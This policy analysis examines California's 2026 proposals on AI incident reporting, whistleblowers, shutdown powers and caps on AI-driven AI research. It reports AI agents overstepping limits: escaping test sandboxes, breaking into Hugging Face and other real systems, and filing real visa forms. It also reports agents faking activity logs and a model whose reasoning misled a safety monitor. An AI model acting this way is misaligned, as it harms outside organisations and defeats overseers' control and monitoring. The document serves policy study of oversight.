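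The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) begins with a science-fiction scenario in which an AI system attacks air traffic control and locks out its operators by changing the passwords on its own servers. A switch that relied on those passwords would be useless, but the operators could still disconnect the servers by hand if they knew which ones to disconnect. The scenario is therefore a good reason to have more than one kind of switch.

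The hardest objection to answer is that the power has limited reach. In the personal newsletter *The Wrong Lever*, adakonig argues that an off-switch works only on what obeys it. California could order Anthropic to turn off its servers, but an order would do little about stolen copies, openly released weights or a company abroad that ignores it. If the state used the power carelessly, customers might move to models that nobody can turn off, because those would seem more dependable.

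The Hugging Face break-in began inside a company that controlled its own model and could have stopped its agents if it had understood what they were doing. A tested containment protocol would have been useful in a case like that, while a state order would have helped only if officials had known about the danger in time.

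## Which AI incidents companies must report

The Hugging Face break-in had been public for just over two months when Newsom signed his order. In Cal OES's view, OpenAI never had to report it to the state. Question (d) was how to widen the definition of a critical safety incident to cover such cases.

### The four categories in SB 53

AGORA's copy of SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three of them require that someone was hurt, though a catastrophe can also qualify if it caused enormous property damage.

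| Category | Key words of the act | Harm required |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of or tampering with a model | "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" | Death or bodily injury |
| Catastrophe | "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage |
| Loss of control | "Loss of control of a frontier model" | Death or bodily injury |
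| Deception | "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" | None, but the deception must show "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

A model's deception doesn't have to be reported if it happens during a test "designed to elicit this behavior". Theft of a model has to be reported only if somebody is injured as a result, even if a foreign government has copied the company's best model.

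A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. The 24-hour warning about imminent danger to life need not go to Cal OES. On the reporting form, developers have to give only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to.

### What happened in 2026

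OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the break-in to May. OpenAI was training new research models and had meant to keep many of the agents off the internet and isolated from each other. On 12 May an agent left a note for others in a shared software store, and on 26 May an agent reached the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who dealt with an outage on 5 July did not realize that the agents had been communicating. They repaired the system and restarted tests of the models' hacking skills.

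The agents got back online by 8 July. Many were stuck on test questions that no OpenAI model had answered correctly, and they looked for solutions elsewhere. On 11 July they broke into Hugging Face's servers, and over the following days they took some private data. About 1,200 found the agents' improvised message board, and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local's account of METR's inquiry.

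Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, and the company connected the two events the next day. It notified Hugging Face and disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July. A week later, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services during it.

Anthropic then searched its own records of 141,006 test runs and described the review in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The company began on 23 July, found three incidents by the next day, notified its testing partner and the affected organisations on 27 July, and published its findings on 30 July. In all three incidents, Claude was attempting a hacking exercise against a fictional target. Anthropic had told Claude it had no internet access, but a mistake had left the test environment, built by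 the outside firm Irregular, connected to the internet.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, and continued after identifying the company as real. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems, and used what it collected to get into a security company's systems. An unreleased research model broke into one company's application but stopped when it worked out where it was. Anthropic could reach only two of the three organisations at first, and neither had noticed anything.

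In August, while gathering records for METR, Anthropic found a fourth case, about seven months after it happened. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

Less is public about the other companies. Meta has disclosed that its AI gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Mission Local cites a Reuters report linking OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed. OpenAI disclosed six more incidents on 16 September, two days before the order (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

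### Which of them the companies had to report

Companies probably did not have to report any of these incidents. No account of them mentions a death, an injury, or damage anywhere near $1 billion, so only the deception category could apply.

| Incident | How it came to light | Evidence that the AI deceived its developer | Reportable under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected it | Agents faked parts of their activity logs | Arguable, but Cal OES said no |
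| Anthropic, three cases found in July | The company's review | Anthropic found no attempt at concealment | Almost certainly not |
| Anthropic, the January case | A further search in August | None found in a preliminary assessment | Probably not |
| Meta | The company's disclosure | None reported | Probably not |
| Google | Press report | None reported | Probably not |
| OpenAI and the German website | Press report | None reported | Probably not |

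Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, tested the Hugging Face case against each part of the deception category. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, though there was little public evidence on whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The exception for tests arguably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The requirement of "materially increased catastrophic risk" looked hardest to meet, because the agents had caused limited financial harm and no injuries, let alone mass casualties.

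They wrote in July, and the Cal OES official told the Assembly on 10 August that the case "did not meet the threshold". Both came before METR and Redwood Research published their findings, including the faked logs, on 26 August. The argument for deception is therefore stronger than when the state dismissed it. OpenAI has also called the incident a "warning shot" about dangerous actions that no human directed, which makes it harder to argue that the agents revealed nothing about catastrophic risk. A court might still side with Cal OES, but a duty to report shouldn't depend on such a close argument.

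The Mythos 5 case shows how hard it can be to decide whether a model's behavior was "deceptive." Anthropic concluded that the model never tried to hide its actions. But the model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite good evidence that it wasn't. When Anthropic later ran a new monitoring system over the records, this reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. The case doesn't count as deception if that requires an intention to mislead, though nobody has a reliable way to establish what a model intended. The answer is less clear if it's enough that the model's reasoning would defeat the monitoring.

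Arnold and Llerena also object that the law gets the order of reporting and investigation backwards. A company often can't tell whether an incident involved deception or a higher risk of catastrophe until someone has investigated it, and one purpose of a report is to prompt that investigation.

### What counts as loss of control

SB 53 uses "loss of control" without defining it. The phrase could apply only when the people responsible for an AI system try to stop it and can't, or whenever the system goes beyond the limits they set, whether or not they notice.

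A definition based on failed attempts to stop the system might exclude even the Hugging Face break-in, since OpenAI began halting the tests on the day of its alert. Newsom's order calls for a definition that includes the recent incidents, so the definition has to be based on whether the system exceeded its limits. But that would also cover a coding assistant that deletes the wrong file. A workable law would need a further condition, such as the system entering something that belongs to an outsider or getting past a safeguard meant to contain it.

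Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a case in which an agent exceeded its permissions. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported the case on 4 August. It had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model then took a series of unauthorised actions online. This should count as a reportable incident even though the model didn't escape from anything, because its permission to use the internet didn't cover those actions.

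Incidents involving a misconfigured test are harder to classify. In July Anthropic described its first three cases as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because of human error in the setup. By September it had changed its mind and found that the models had reasoned in a biased and reckless way. If California exempted incidents caused by configuration errors, a company could have decided in good faith in July that it had nothing to report. The duty to report should depend on what the system did, and the investigation should determine fault.

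Near misses are valuable to learn from but easy to over-report. If a monitor stops an agent after it has found a way out but before it has touched anyone else's computer, the company learns as much about its safeguards as it would from a break-in. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief published on the day of the order, recommends requiring companies to report near misses, along with incidents during training, testing and internal use. But models in training probe their surroundings fairly often, and OpenAI found that this probing became more frequent during one of the training runs behind the July incident. A separate report for each attempt would not be useful, though a quarterly count might show a worrying trend.

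Misuse by a person isn't loss of control if the system does what that person wants. Fortune (2025) reported Anthropic's account of an espionage campaign in which AI did most of the hacking. The spies controlled the AI, though presumably without Anthropic's approval. California may want companies to report such cases, but it should create a separate category for them. The same applies to the unauthorised users who got into an earlier Mythos model in April, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). Using a model isn't the same as obtaining its weights, so a theft category might miss their case even without the injury requirement.

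Some losses of control are trivial. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that Anthropic had asked to complete a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August, none of which the department processed. The incident did not need to be reported within hours, but the model had acted on a government website without permission, and doing the same with another form might have more serious consequences.

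### Forty-eight hours instead of 15 days

GovOps recommended that companies report more safety incidents to government agencies and report critical ones within 48 hours, according to Lost Coast Outpost. The governor justified the changes by citing "dozens of recent incidents" in which models had escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. Neither account includes a new definition or any mention of the 24-hour rule. The definition matters more than the deadline, because a shorter deadline under the existing definition would probably not have led to any more reports of the incidents above.

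If the law had covered the Hugging Face case, the reporting deadline would have depended on when OpenAI "discovered" the incident, and at least four moments could count as the discovery.

| What counts as discovery | Report due within 48 hours | Report due within 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| Staff see forbidden internet access, late May (say 31 May) | 2 June | 15 June |
| OpenAI opens a security incident, 5 July | 7 July | 20 July |
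| A security alert reveals the agents' activity, 19 July | 21 July | 3 August |
| OpenAI makes the link to Hugging Face, 20 July | 22 July | 4 August |

OpenAI went public on 21 July, so it could have met either deadline if discovery came on 19 or 20 July. If discovery came in late May, both deadlines would have passed weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The change would have mattered only if the clock had started on 5 July. A 48-hour report would then have reached the state four days before the break-in, and a 15-day report nine days after it.

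Reporting the outage would probably have helped more inside OpenAI than at Cal OES, which was unlikely to have prevented the attack on the basis of a short notice. Someone at OpenAI would have had to ask whether anyone had seen similar behaviour before, and the team that had noticed it in May could have answered. For this to work, the definition of a reportable incident would have to cover near misses, since on 5 July the agents had not yet broken into Hugging Face.

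Anthropic identified its first three cases on Friday 24 July. A 48-hour deadline would have expired that Sunday, a day before Anthropic told the affected organisations, while a 15-day deadline would have expired on 8 August.

Other governments already have shorter deadlines for at least some incidents.

| Rules | Deadline for a first report | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger to life | The four categories above |
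| California, November proposal | 48 hours | A wider set of incidents |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | The same definition as SB 53 |
| European Union, code of practice | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Serious incidents, by type |

New York's deadline is the one Governor Kathy Hochul announced when she signed the act in December 2025, and it runs from when the company determines that an incident has occurred. New York's shorter deadline is less useful than it looks because, according to Arnold and Llerena, the state defines a critical safety incident exactly as Illinois and California do. An earlier New York bill had a broader definition, which its sponsor's office told the San Francisco Public Press could include "events that haven't yet led to harm".

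The European deadlines come from the code of practice for general-purpose AI that the European Commission published in July 2025, which companies can sign to show they comply with the AI Act. Signatories have 2 days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property or the environment. California could usefully copy the separate category for cybersecurity breaches, which applies even if no one is injured. OpenAI notified the European authorities about the Hugging Face break-in, according to GovAI, but the European rules don't require an independent investigation.

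The federal government also took an interest after the visa forms came to light. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) reported the administration's demand on 9 October in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. Hoefer describes it as a call for developers to disclose incidents immediately. A White House task force then put a defence official in charge of designing a reporting process. SB 53 already allows Cal OES to accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal standard, so a company might not have to report twice. California would have good reason to align its form and deadlines with the federal process if that process were better established, but it is only weeks old.

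Even a much wider state definition would miss incidents outside the frontier companies, because SB 53 merely encourages reports about less powerful models. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites University of Toronto researchers who demonstrated in June that freely available models could power a self-spreading computer worm. Frontier developers might not know about such an attack. Victims and researchers can already report incidents to Cal OES, but the office only has to review reports from developers. Requiring it to review credible reports from the public as well would improve the law at little expense.

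### Contractors and former employees

A company may hide an incident instead of reporting it, so the state also relies on insiders. GovOps recommended extending SB 53's whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. The Legislature had earlier considered protecting contractors but dropped the provision. The California Assembly (2025) analysis of a July 2025 draft describes protection for "employees and contractors".

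The Anthropic cases are a good reason to include contractors. All four happened in tests built by an outside partner, whose staff could have been the first to notice a problem. SB 53 doesn't currently protect those staff, because they aren't employees of the frontier developer. An engineer at the testing firm who reported the problem to the state could lose the firm an important client. A good bill would therefore stop the developer from punishing the firm and the firm from punishing the engineer.

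Former employees can't be fired, but a company can still sue them over a confidentiality agreement or give them a bad reference. They may still be freer to speak than current employees, who depend on the company for a salary. Koch (2026), who has helped AI whistleblowers, argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that recent firings at OpenAI exposed the dangers of self-policing. Koch is an advocate, but staff who have just watched colleagues lose their jobs do have an obvious reason to stay quiet until they leave.

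As Lost Coast Outpost describes it, the proposal changes which kinds of worker the law protects but doesn't mention the separate requirement that a whistleblower's job involve managing the risk of critical incidents. If that requirement remained, a contractor who tested models might gain protection but one who maintained servers would not, even though the first signs of trouble at OpenAI appeared in ordinary software infrastructure.

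### Too many reports, or reports too early

Cal OES has defended the narrow definition. A spokesperson told Mission Local that the act isn't meant to capture every security breach involving an AI company. This is a fair concern, because an office that receives thousands of reports about minor glitches may overlook a serious one.

Anthropic's second search covered about 481 million records, of which an automated first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access. After a closer review, the company found the same four incidents and no others as serious. A law that required companies to report every automated flag would overwhelm Cal OES, while one limited to confirmed break-ins at outside organisations would have produced four reports from Anthropic. The visa forms and other milder cases would fall between these two thresholds, and companies could list them in the summaries of internal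 risk that large developers already send to Cal OES.

Early reports can also be wrong. Anthropic had to correct its July account because it missed the January case and was too generous to the models. The company blamed the overconfident explanation partly on its wish to disclose quickly. But its basic account of what the models had done to outside systems held up much better than its explanation of why. A 48-hour notice should therefore contain the facts, such as which model was involved, whose systems it entered and whether it is still active, and the explanation can follow weeks later.

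Arnold and Llerena support that two-step approach when a quick report would interfere with containing the damage. They want much wider reporting but are less concerned about speed, and they suggest that companies may be able to report events like the Hugging Face break-in on a relaxed timetable. They're probably right that the full analysis can wait. A quick first notice is still worth having when agents may be active in other people's systems, because the victims may not know the agents are there.

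Companies might respond to a wider reporting duty by looking less carefully for incidents. The reporting deadline runs from when a company discovers an incident, and Anthropic found its cases only because it voluntarily reviewed its records. A less diligent competitor would have had nothing to report and would have looked safer. GovAI recommends specifying which data developers must preserve and piloting a safe harbour, which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly. California should probably do both, but the safe harbour should cover only the report, so that a company can't escape responsibility for a break-in by reporting it early.

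Cal OES's capacity is a more serious problem than the number of reports. The office runs the state's cybersecurity centre, and the Governor of California (2026) said in August that the state was expanding the centre's role. Its staff should be able to assess a break-in, but judging whether a model deceived its developer takes a different skill, and the state would probably need help from independent verification organisations. Cal OES would also need the power to ask follow-up questions, since it couldn't learn from the present form how an agent escaped or whether the company had ignored earlier warnings.

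Cal OES also needs to be able to pass on what it learns. SB 53 lets it send incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but doesn't list the companies under attack as recipients. If OpenAI had reported on 12 July that its agents were inside Hugging Face's servers, the act would have given Cal OES no express authority to send Hugging Face the report. A bill could fix this by requiring the developer to warn anyone affected at the same time as it notifies the state.

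## Limits on using AI to build more capable AI

According to the Governor of California's summary, GovOps proposed a new state power to "cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement" (RSI), which means using AI to build more capable AI. Unlike the proposals on auditors and incident reports, which would check what companies do, a cap would stop some of their research. Developers would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, according to Lost Coast Outpost. None of the four questions in Newsom's order was about RSI, but the order told GovOps to cover "at least the following", so the agency could add the topic.

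### What counts as self-improvement

The governor's office describes recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a scenario in which a model "can design its own successor without human input". The process is recursive because each successor can then design the next. Companies already use AI in their research, but not to this extent.

| Kind of work | What the AI does | What people do | Position in late 2026 |
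|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written code | Writes and repairs the programs that engineers ask for | Decide what to build and check the result | Routine |
| Automated research under human direction | Proposes experiments, runs them and interprets the results | Choose the goal and decide how to use the findings | Under way on some projects |
| RSI | Designs and trains a successor that can do the same | Nothing essential | Not reached |

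Anthropic produces 80 per cent of its code with its own tool, Claude Code, according to Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI. Engineers can have the tool write most of their code and still make all the important decisions, so the figure can make the tool's role look larger than it is.

Better evidence comes from Anthropic's research findings, as summarised by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. In one long-running experiment, the company's models now clearly beat people at speeding up the training of an AI model when given the same amount of time. In another, the models proposed and tested their own ideas on an open problem in AI safety. They improved performance by 97 per cent in five to seven days, while two human researchers managed 23 per cent in a similar time. Two people are a very small comparison group, and Anthropic chose the problem, but the models were doing research,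 not just coding.

On the day Newsom signed his order, Barrett (2026) reported in *AI is now building its own successor* that two disclosures from leading laboratories that week showed AI increasingly building its next version. IFP notes that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic estimate they will fully automate their research by 2028, which implies that they have not done so yet.

A law that copied the governor's phrase "without human input" would restrict nothing that companies are known to do today, and a company could avoid it by having one employee approve each step. *Gavin Newsom Wants an Emergency Brake on AI. Here's His Plan* (McCormick, 2026) defines recursive self-improvement (RSI) as AI systems that "help design and build" their successors, which would cover every Anthropic engineer's use of Claude Code. A workable definition would have to fall between these two. It could depend, for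 example, on whether AI chooses the experiments and whether anyone examines the results before they go into the next model.

### How the subject reached the report

Companies had been raising the subject for months. In early June, Anthropic published a report saying that it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause frontier development, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic calls for global slowdown in advanced AI development* (2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the Hugging Face break-in, which came after Anthropic's report, had forced his company to pause its own model training, and that he later said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

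The employees' letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, noted that senior executives were among the signatories. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, both signed. The number of signatories later passed 1,300.

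The letter's signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and the newsletter writer thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stressed that the request was to prepare ways of coordinating later. GovOps went further than the signatories by proposing that a single state have the power to limit the work. The letter is good evidence that people close to the technology were worried, but weaker evidence about what would happen because, as IFP points out, it gives no specific justification for its claims.

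Ro Khanna, a California congressman, wanted to go further still. In late September he was planning a federal bill that would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist and impose criminal penalties, according to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026).

In November, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed a narrower limit. A company that had built a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. The GovOps report came out the same month, and there is no public evidence that either document influenced the other. The governor's release gives only a general reason for the cap, citing concern that companies are trying to set up a "self-sustaining loop" of AI building AI.

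### The argument for a cap

The case for capping the use of AI to build more capable AI depends on all four of these claims: automation speeds up AI progress, safety testing can't keep up with the faster progress, people can no longer follow what the AI is building, and a state can measure such automation well enough to limit it.

**Automation speeds up progress.** According to IFP, the length of software task that AI can complete has been doubling roughly every seven months, measured by how long a person would need. METR's simple forecast is that AI will be able to do more than 99 per cent of AI research tasks by 2032, several years later than the companies' own estimates.

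Automating part of a research project speeds up the whole project by less than it speeds up that part. Suppose that writing code takes up half of a project's time, and AI makes the coding ten times faster. The project still takes 55 per cent as long as before, so it goes less than twice as fast. A shortage of data or computing power may also slow progress, or AI may improve mainly at problems whose answers are easy to check.

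Anthropic's own benchmarks suggested that its Mythos models had started a steeper trend in capability, but independent benchmarks from the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August. In November, Epoch reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had beaten the earlier trend. That is some evidence of acceleration, but it does not show that automated research caused it.

**Faster progress outruns testing.** Companies already struggle to keep up. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January break-in. If a model with the same fault had been building a successor every month, seven more generations would have existed by then, and any of them might have inherited the fault. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta said that OpenAI had acknowledged 79 other incidents involving lost control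 of models or access to outside networks. Bonta is suing the company, so his count may not be impartial, but if it is roughly right, OpenAI's controls were failing often.

The best reply is that automation can also speed up safety work. Anthropic's models did very well against the two researchers on a safety problem, and a broad cap might have prevented that project. This reply is stronger for some dangers than for others. A company can have AI test a new model overnight, but developing and distributing a defence against an engineered virus takes much longer. IFP expects automated research to be most worrying in fields like this, where attackers can use a new capability long before defenders are ready.

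**People lose sight of what the AI is building.** The governor's release warns of "a loss of human visibility into and control of" AI development. AI systems that do research may be easier to follow than human researchers, because a company can log every command they run, but somebody has to read the logs. Anthropic needed an automated scan to search its own records for break-ins. If companies use AI to check the research, people's knowledge of the work will depend on how far they can trust the AI that checks it.

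Even if a company keeps track of its automated research, the public could lose sight of it. IFP warns that such research might widen the gap between the models a company uses internally and those it sells. A company whose internal models were far ahead would have considerable power that outsiders could not see. A cap on automated research would narrow the gap only indirectly. Disclosure would address it better and be much less burdensome.

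To enforce a cap on automated AI research, a state must be able to measure that research. Companies know how much computing power they have because they pay for it, but it is harder to establish what they use it for.

A state also can't regulate every competitor. Axios described the AI companies as facing a prisoner's dilemma, in which each might prefer that everyone slow down but would lose by slowing down alone. A California law could solve this for the companies it covers, but it would worsen their position against those it doesn't. McCormick reported that when Newsom brought up the objection about China on 1 December, he dismissed it with a swear word and said that China understands regulation. Even if China does understand regulation, a Chinese laboratory might not match a Californian cap. IFP takes the problem more seriously. It wants the United States to develop technology for verifying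 what data centres are doing, discuss guidelines with China, and tighten chip controls so that American companies have a bigger lead and can accept some delay.

The claim about testing seems the strongest of the four, because the incidents of 2026 support it without the need for a forecast. The claim about measurement is the weakest, which is a good reason to require disclosure now and to make any cap depend on what the disclosures show.

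### A cap or a ban

The governor's office describes an authority to impose a cap, and Johnson similarly writes in Lost Coast Outpost that the report would "allow government limits on the use of AI to design AI". Charlie Bullock of LawAI instead read it as a ban and approved, expressing surprise in a reaction collected by the governor's office at finding "we're BANNING RECURSIVE SELF-IMPROVEMENT" on page six.

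These descriptions may be compatible, since a cap of zero is a ban. GovOps could also have treated different kinds of automated research differently. The governor's release refers to capping "the most dangerous modes", so the state might ban a model from building its successor unsupervised but only limit research that people direct. Bullock's social media post was partly a joke, though he had evidently read the page he cited. An authority to cap is the better description, because the governor's office and Johnson both support it and it doesn't exclude a ban.

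A ban would apply to companies as soon as the law took effect, while an authority would affect them only once an official used it, which might never happen. Neither the governor's summary nor Johnson's list specifies the cap's level, what would trigger it or which official would set it.

Newsom seemed to have a gradual measure in mind. When asked about recursive self-improvement on 1 December, he said of the kill switch that "no one can find it", and described his administration's alternative as "an emergency brake that can throttle" and eventually slow things down. This is an odd fit with a cap, which would apply all the time rather than only when something goes wrong. The state may well want both, but it would need different evidence for each. Officials would have to show that a particular company's research had become dangerous before using the brake, and that research above a certain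 level is usually dangerous before setting a cap.

### Three ways to set the limit

State Senator Josh Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act, introduced on 7 December, would cap the share of computing power that a company may devote to recursive self-improvement (RSI) and make companies wait before using new models internally to train others. Cal OES would review both limits every quarter. Becker said the bill would apply to the five laboratories moving fastest.

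A limit on the share of a company's chips used for automated research is simple, but it favours big companies. At 10 per cent, a company with 100,000 chips could use 10,000 of them for this research, and one with a million chips could use 100,000. A company could also do more of this research every year without breaking the limit by buying more chips. A limit on the absolute amount would avoid this, but officials would have to raise or lower it as chips and methods improved. Quarterly reviews would help, if Cal OES could find staff who understood the numbers.

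A waiting period, like the one Amodei proposed, doesn't require anyone to measure computing power. Another advantage is that it slows development proportionally more as research speeds up. If a company takes 180 days to build each generation of models, a 90-day wait would stretch that to 270 days, 1.5 times as long. If automation cut the building time to 30 days, the same wait would stretch it to 120 days, four times as long. No matter how fast its models worked, the company could produce only about four generations a year, or six with a 60-day wait.

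Deciding what counts as a "much stronger" model is difficult. A company could avoid the wait by making many small improvements, none large enough to qualify, so the law would have to compare each model with the last one that had completed a wait. The time would also be wasted unless somebody used it for testing. Ending the wait when an independent verifier had finished testing would make more sense than setting a fixed number of days, provided there were enough verifiers to avoid a queue.

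The state could instead act only when it saw signs of danger. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) describes Becker's bill as closer to this approach. If AI was advancing fast enough to threaten security or developers' control of their systems, Cal OES could restrict automated research, delay the internal use of new models, or make companies devote a percentage of their computing power to reducing risks.

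IFP recommends a conditional approach of this kind for the federal government. Officials would set thresholds for the riskiest automated research, and a company that crossed one would have an incentive to move staff and computing power into safety work or new uses for existing models. IFP argues that AI might still improve much faster than it does today. A company could keep applying the models it already had, which partly answers the objection that a cap would delay new medicines and other benefits. But the approach depends on officials setting the thresholds before anyone crosses them, and nobody yet knows how much automated research is too much.

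### What a report on computing power would show

The November report's disclosure duty could supply some of the missing evidence. SB 53 already makes large developers send Cal OES summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, but it doesn't require them to report how much of their research the models do.

The figures below show the percentage of its computing power that an imaginary company used for each purpose in two months of the same year.

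| Purpose | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 50 | 45 |
| Training new models | 25 | 25 |
| Experiments chosen by staff | 18 | 8 |
| Experiments chosen and run by AI | 2 | 17 |
| Safety testing | 5 | 5 |

Measured by computing power, AI chose a tenth of the experiments in January and about two-thirds by June. Safety testing's share of the total stayed the same, although the research had changed completely. An official reading these figures would have good reason to call the company and ask who was reviewing the results.

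If the company had also doubled its total computing power between January and June, AI-run experiments would have used 17 times as much computing power in June as in January, but the percentages would show only an 8.5-fold increase. Companies should therefore have to report amounts as well as shares, and Johnson's description of the proposal does refer to the "amount of computing resources".

Even the amounts of computing power would not reflect improvements in efficiency. If the June model needed only a third as much computing power for each experiment, the number of AI-run experiments would have risen 51-fold. Automated research is meant partly to improve efficiency, so the reports could become less informative as the research succeeded. A company could also use efficiency gains to do far more research while staying under a cap on computing power.

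The report would also depend on how the company classified its work. Suppose an AI drafts 500 experiments every night and a manager approves the whole list each morning. The company could move all 17 per cent into "experiments chosen by staff", and its automated research would appear to have stopped. A cap would give it a strong motive to do this. An independent verifier could catch it by picking experiments at random and asking who thought of each one and how long anyone spent deciding to run it.

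AVERI wants independent verifiers to give first priority to monitoring steps towards recursive self-improvement. It also agrees with the report that any company spending heavily on AI research should count as a large frontier developer, whatever its revenue. The definition would then cover a start-up that used all its computers to improve its own models and had nothing to sell yet.

The amount of computing power a company used would not show what its experiments were about. A thousand attempts to make a model answer faster might use more computing power than a single experiment that taught a model to avoid being monitored. The monthly reports in Becker's bill would at least separate safety work from work on capabilities, and independent evaluators would check the figures, but officials would still need someone inside the company to tell them which experiments to worry about.

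## Turning the recommendations into law

The November report doesn't bind companies. Most of its recommendations will do so only if the Legislature passes a bill, the governor signs it and the law takes effect. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect on 1 January 2028. State agencies can act sooner on a few points, and Attorney General Rob Bonta has already sued OpenAI under existing law.

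### What the state can do without a new law

A California agency can make binding rules only where a statute gives it the authority. SB 813 and AB 1405 give GovOps a fair amount of authority over auditors, but not over AI companies. Cal OES has less authority: it could improve its reporting form and invite companies to report more, but it couldn't enforce a 48-hour deadline, because no statute sets one.

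| Recommendation | What officials can do now | What needs a statute |
|---|---|---|
| Independent verification | Set demanding criteria for IVOs and recognise the first ones | Making companies use an IVO, or letting the state assign one |
| State safety standards | Publish guidance | Making companies follow it |
| Emergency shutdown | Ask a court for an injunction | Letting an official order a shutdown directly |
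| Wider and faster incident reports | Invite voluntary reports | Changing the definition and the deadline |
| Whistleblower protection | Explain existing rights to workers | Covering contractors and former employees |
| Limits on recursive self-improvement (RSI) | Study the internal-risk summaries that large developers already file | Capping the work, or requiring figures on computing power |

The state has more freedom as a customer. A governor could refuse to buy AI from a company that has no independent verifier, and Newsom had already used an executive order in 2026 to start changing the rules for AI contractors. This would work only on companies that value the state's business, since others could stop selling to it.

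The California Emergency Services Act also allows a governor to proclaim a state of emergency when people or property face extreme peril, and it lists cyberterrorism among the possible causes. Using the act to shut down a model would be new. A company could argue that an escaped agent with no terrorist behind it doesn't qualify, although the list of causes is not exhaustive.

### The suit against OpenAI

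Bonta's suit, filed the week the recommendations came out, tests how far existing law reaches. According to Focal News, it alleges that OpenAI failed to secure and monitor its model tests adequately over the summer and disclosed the Hugging Face break-in and related incidents too late.

California's general consumer law lets the Attorney General sue over unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices, so a case against an AI company does not have to rely on SB 53. This helps the state because Cal OES had told the Assembly that the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

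A lawsuit can achieve some of what the recommendations would not deliver until 2028. The court can make OpenAI hand over records, including ones that METR and Redwood Research never saw. If the company settles, it might accept an outside monitor. But a settlement would bind only OpenAI, and a contested case could last for years.

Bonta is also sponsoring one of the new bills, which he said he supports as a way to address the issues underlying the suit. That makes it easier for OpenAI's lawyers to argue, as they may well do, that the state wouldn't need a new law if the old one covered the company's conduct. This isn't a strong argument, since legislatures often pass laws to remove doubt. Bonta's office is also investigating xAI's chatbot Grok and monitoring companies' compliance with SB 53.

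### The calendar

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 November 2026 | Newsom releases the recommendations |
| 7 December 2026 | The Legislature returns and members introduce the first bills |
| 4 January 2027 | Xavier Becerra succeeds Newsom |
| 7 January 2027 | Committees can start to hear bills introduced on 7 December |
| 1 May 2027 | GovOps's deadline for the IVO application rules |
| Mid-September 2027 | The Legislature normally finishes its work for the year |
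| 1 January 2028 | Ordinary laws passed in 2027 take effect |

The state constitution bars the Legislature from acting on a bill in regular session until the 31st day after its introduction, unless three-quarters of a house votes to waive the wait. For bills introduced on 7 December, the wait ends three days after Newsom leaves office, so Becerra rather than Newsom will almost certainly decide whether to sign any resulting bills.

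Becerra has promised to move quickly. He pledged to work with the Legislature to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law," according to Lost Coast Outpost. He also said that companies should not grade their own safety, according to Newsroom America, and called the recommendations a starting point, which leaves him free to drop some of them. He has been less specific about the cap on RSI than about incident reporting and shutdown authority.

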